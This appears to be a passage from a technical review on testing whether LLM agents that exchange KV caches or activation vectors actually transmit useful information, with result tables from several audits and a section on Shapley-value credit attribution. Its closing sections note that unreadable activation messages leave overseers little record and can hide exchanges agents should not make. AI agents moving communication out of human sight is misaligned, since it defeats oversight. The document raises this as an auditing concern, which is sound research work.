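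The simplest experiment is the *mismatched-message control*, which gives the receiver a well-formed message from a different question and keeps everything else the same. If accuracy doesn't change, the receiver gained nothing from the question-specific information in the right message.

### Six versions of one message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran this control on LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass a KV cache down a chain. They kept the receiver's prompt fixed and changed only the cache:

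- The *true* cache comes from the question that the receiver has to answer.
- The *mismatched* cache comes from another question in the same batch of twenty.
- The *zeroed* cache has the right size, but every number in it is 0.
- The *random* cache contains random numbers with the same average and spread as the true one.
- The *answer-free* cache comes from a sender that worked normally on facts that can't answer the question.
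- In the *text* version, the sender's facts appear in the receiver's prompt, to check that the receiver can do the task at all.

The mismatched cache is the most informative comparison. Across a batch, the receiver gets exactly the same caches as in the true condition, but paired with the wrong questions, so unusual cache values can't explain a drop in accuracy. Zeroed or random caches are a weaker test because they are unlike anything the model processes in ordinary use, which could itself lower accuracy.

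### When only the sender has the answer

In the first set of tests, the sender read a list of four invented facts such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question naming one of the signal words and had to choose the matching name from four options. Random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs of 500 questions each.

| Model | True | Mismatched | Answer-free | Zeroed | Facts as text |
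|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 8.9 | 22.7 | 3.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| phi-4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored 100% in every run with the true cache and between 23% and 25% with the answer-free cache. The true cache therefore carried the facts, and the receiver used them. With the mismatched cache, the receiver scored below guessing because it relied on that cache. About 64% of its answers were correct for the question the cache came from, compared with 21% to 23% with the answer-free cache.

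The result held when Cheng and colleagues wrote the facts as short paragraphs instead of a list. When they gave the receiver the facts as text along with a cache, it answered every question correctly, even if the cache was mismatched.

It is less clear which part of the cache carried the facts. When each agent passed on only the entries for its latent steps and dropped those for its prompt, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both true and mismatched caches. This suggests that the stored prompt carried the facts, not the "latent thoughts". But most outputs in that test contained no readable answer, so the shortened cache may have kept the receiver from working properly. Baquero and Brito's control, described earlier, suggests instead that the latent steps matter, since their receiver failed when it got prompts without them.

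### When the receiver could solve the task alone

Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary benchmarks, where sender and receiver see the same question. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and MedQA has medical exam questions. The table shows accuracy in percent over five runs of 500 questions.

| Model and task | No message | True | Mismatched | Zeroed | True minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
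| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | +0.4 |

Replacing the correct cache with a mismatched one barely changed the receiver's accuracy. Random caches brought accuracy close to zero, so the receiver was certainly processing what it received. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller model scored seven points lower with a message than without one, whatever the message was about.

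Because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, Cheng and colleagues tested whether they could rule out an effect of more than 2.8 points in either direction. They took this margin from Zou and colleagues, who report an average gain of 2.8% for LatentMAS over the same chain exchanging text. Cheng and colleagues could rule out such an effect for all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a task, including two with the 14B model. In two tests with Mistral-Nemo, they also found no advantage for the true cache, but could not rule out an effect of that size after correcting for multiple tests.

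The control doesn't refute the 2.8% gain, because the gain compares caches with text and the control compares right caches with wrong ones. But it does mean that question-specific information in the cache probably can't account for the whole gain on these tasks. GSM8K and ARC-Challenge were also easy for the models. The receiver alone already scored 92% to 97%, so a message had little room to help. On MedQA the receiver scored only 64% alone, but the right cache was hardly better than a wrong one there either. The LatentMAS paper also used harder tests, such as AIME, but these have too few questions for a design that needs 500.

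### The MedQA case

MedQA shows how a test without the mismatched control can mislead. Zeroing the cache cost 14.7 points, which looks like strong evidence of communication, but mismatching it cost only 0.4. The no-message result splits the 14.7 points into three parts:

- 3.7 points (from 60.5% to 64.2%) are harm that a zeroed cache does compared with no cache.
- 10.6 points (from 64.2% to 74.8%) are a gain from any well-formed cache, even one about another patient.
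- 0.4 points (from 74.8% to 75.2%) come from having the right cache.

Part of the gain from any cache comes from the receiver giving its answers in a readable format. Without a message, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 outputs contained no readable answer and counted as wrong. With the true cache, only 34 did. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time alone and 76% with the cache. The unreadable outputs may have been on the harder questions, so this doesn't show that the message did harm. Still, if we compared only "message" with "no message", we would attribute an 11-point gain to communication when little of it has to do with medicine.

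### The same test on three systems

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with invented facts on two other methods, KVComm and Cache-to-Cache. KVComm (not to be confused with KVCOMM) sends only selected layers of the cache, chosen by how much attention they receive on sample questions and by their depth in the model. Cache-to-Cache translates one model's cache for another. The receiver was Qwen3-8B in all three cases, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

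| Method | What the receiver gets | True | Mismatched | Answer-free | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 11 of 36 layers | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translated cache | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

With KVComm, the true cache beat every control in every run, so it carried some of the facts, but it scored only about nine points higher than a mismatched cache. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts with Cache-to-Cache. Its zeroed cache scored far lower than the others, so a test without a mismatched cache would have suggested that the method worked.

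These results apply to one configuration of each method. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2026) used different models and tasks and report accuracy comparable to that of a model that reads all the text itself, and Cheng and colleagues had to adapt their code to Qwen3-8B. *Cache-to-Cache* mostly tests a much smaller receiver, Qwen3-0.6B.

There is evidence that Cache-to-Cache helps that small receiver. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 742 science questions from OpenBookQA. It answered 38% correctly alone, 47% with a text message and 49% with Cache-to-Cache. In a pair of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the receiver got 83% alone, 87% with text and 81% with Cache-to-Cache. A method that helps a weak receiver can therefore be useless or harmful to a strong one.

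Li, Yang and colleagues also examined a common argument for combining several sources, which is that an ideal chooser among their answers would score higher than the receiver alone. They calculated the score of a chooser that is right whenever the receiver alone, the text version or the cache version is right. Inputs with no information about the answer, such as reordered options or a message written for another question, reproduced a median 76% of the chooser's gain over the receiver alone when the researchers matched how often the answers changed. Anything that changes answers will make some wrong ones right by luck, and each additional sender adds another chance of this happening.

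### A second audit of LatentMAS

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, audited LatentMAS independently at about the same time. They compared no message, the right message and a message about another question of similar length. In a fourth condition, the receiver wrote the message to itself with the same amount of computation. The effect of adding the message then splits exactly into two parts:

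effect of the right message = effect of another question's message + extra effect of having the right one

The table gives these effects in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model and task | Questions | Right message | Another question's message | Extra effect of the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
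| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the message seems to have no effect because receiving any cache lowered accuracy and the right content recovered most of the loss. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the message helped a lot, but messages about other problems also produced more than half of that gain.

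Both audits conclude that a change in accuracy doesn't reveal what the receiver used, but they differ on how close to zero the effect of the right content is. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Zhang and Emu estimate 5.2 points from 100 questions, while Cheng and colleagues estimate 1.5 points from 500. The estimate from the larger sample deserves more weight, though the settings also differed. Zhang and Emu's sample was too small to show that any effect was negligible. Their MATH-500 results leave open the possibility that the right message matters more on harder problems.

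Comparing the sender's message with one the receiver writes itself tests whether a second agent was necessary. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own. But it also did about 8 points better with a sender's message about a different problem, so most of the advantage did not come from the sender's work on the problem. With 40 questions, a 10-point difference is only four answers.

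Zhang and Emu also distinguish what a message contains from how the receiver uses it. A program may be able to tell from a cache whether the sender's answer was correct, even if the receiver doesn't use that information. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026) found such a signal in the hidden states of a four-agent system. The signal was equally strong in single agents, so it came from the underlying model, not the collaboration.

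### Wrong messages can be worse than none

The mismatched control shows whether the receiver uses a message, but the size of the drop in performance doesn't measure how much the message helps. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) applied the control to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. They gave each of two agents one necessary science fact and trained a small network to exchange four vectors between them.

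The receiver scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. The right messages therefore raised accuracy by about 8 points, while misleading content in the wrong ones lowered it by about 26. A full report needs the no-message score to separate these two effects, which together make up the 34-point gap between right and wrong messages.

They also ran a more precise test by changing a single fact on the sender's side. In a task where one agent held a table of codes, swapping one entry changed the receiver's answer to the new code every time.

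### Testing several senders

The benchmark tests by Cheng and colleagues used one sender and one receiver. In the tests with invented facts, the last of four agents received the cache accumulated by the three before it, and the researchers swapped that cache as a whole. Neither design shows which of several senders mattered. The extension to several senders below is based on reasoning, not on a published experiment.

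With n senders, a researcher can swap one sender's message at a time for a mismatched one and leave the others alone. This takes n runs, plus one with no swaps. Finding every interaction between messages requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of right and mismatched messages. Testing only single swaps and pairs is a compromise that takes fewer runs but can miss interactions among three or more messages.

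| Senders | All right, plus single swaps | Pairs as well | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,276 | About 10¹⁵ |

With 500 questions and five repeats per condition, as in the audit, testing five senders takes 15,000 answers if their messages are swapped one at a time and 80,000 if every combination of swaps is tested. A two-model experiment needs only two conditions, so it doesn't show how the number of answers grows with more senders.

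When a test replaces two senders' messages with mismatched ones, the replacements can come from the same other question or from different ones. Two from the same question support the same wrong answer, much as two agreeing debaters do, while two from different questions are closer to noise. In a chain, later agents have already read the earlier agents' caches, so swapping one agent's entries at the end leaves traces of the originals in theirs. The later agents have to run again to remove those traces.

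### Why useful senders can look useless

Suppose three senders all know a code that the receiver needs. The receiver scores 100% if at least one of them passes it on and 25% if none does. Removing any one sender leaves the score unchanged, because the other two still supply the code. Testing the senders one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, even though removing all three lowers the score by 75 percentage points.

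Suppose instead that each of the three senders holds a different third of the code and the receiver must guess unless it has the whole code. Removing any one sender then lowers the score by the full 75 points. The three losses add up to 225 points, three times the largest possible loss.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids both problems. It adds the senders one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average rise in score when it joins. In the first case, the first sender to join adds all 75 points. Each sender comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 25. In the second case, the last sender to join adds all 75 points, so each again gets 25.

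| Case | Loss when one sender is missing | Loss when all are missing | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three know the code | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Each knows a third of it | 75 | 75 | 25 |

The Shapley value divides credit fairly but doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher also needs to test removing each sender on its own. An operator could drop two of the senders in the first case and none in the second.

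*MeClear* (2026) proves the first result for redundant memories stored by one agent, and the same arithmetic applies to senders. This result probably matters in practice, because the four agents in *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* held largely the same information. The results also depend on how researchers remove an agent. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that deleting agents outright gives most of the credit to roles the system can't run without, such as an orchestrator. Asking a language model to judge what would have happened without an agent gave different results.

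Computing the exact Shapley value requires running every combination of senders. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids this by having a language model read the record of a single run and trace which statements support the final answer. In a test with three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than running every combination and ranked the agents in much the same order. It needs messages that a language model can read, so it doesn't work on caches.

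### What an unreadable record costs

Even a complete text record doesn't make errors easy to trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the idea of using a language model to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Given the full records and the correct answer, the best method that only read the record named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

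A group that exchanges activations leaves even less of a written record. In a chain like LatentMAS, only the last agent writes anything, so the text contains none of the other agents' inputs or outputs.

In the concert debate, the text shows which agent made the mistake. When agents send caches instead, an investigator has to rerun the failed question, changing one sender's cache at a time. Even this may not reveal the source if several senders' caches carry the same information.

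A person or another agent can check the sentence "the report was 20% too high" against the source, but they cannot do this with an activation vector that has the same effect on the receiver, because the vector contains no statement to compare.

To review a run later, an investigator would need the stored caches, which take up hundreds of megabytes per question in some of the tests described earlier, and the exact model version that produced them. The model could continue from a cache and describe it in words, but the description might leave out what influenced the receiver.

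Unreadable messages also make it harder to notice when agents exchange something that they should not.

### Do text and activations together solve the problem?

Liu describes a compromise in which agents use activations among themselves and text wherever people need to check the work. HyLaT attaches a short text answer to every message, so a reader can see each agent's answer, count votes and notice which agents changed their answers. The vectors still carry the reasoning, so the reader can't see why an agent changed its answer or whether its vectors match its text.

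One study suggests that most of the useful information in a message may be in the part people can't read. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a chess engine sends a language model 32 vectors along with its suggested moves in words. A version trained on the vectors alone did nearly as well on all six tasks as one trained on both, although it occasionally lost track of the board. When the researchers trained versions with a growing share of the vectors taken from other chess positions, performance fell steadily towards that of a version given only words.

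The mismatched control can also test hybrid messages, which contain both text and vectors. A researcher would swap only the text, only the vectors, or both, and compare the results with those from the original message. If the answers change when the text is swapped but not when the vectors are, the text contains most of the information the receiver used. If only the vector swap changes the answers, the text mainly labels the message. With five senders that each send both parts, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, conditions, so swapping one part at a time is again the realistic option.
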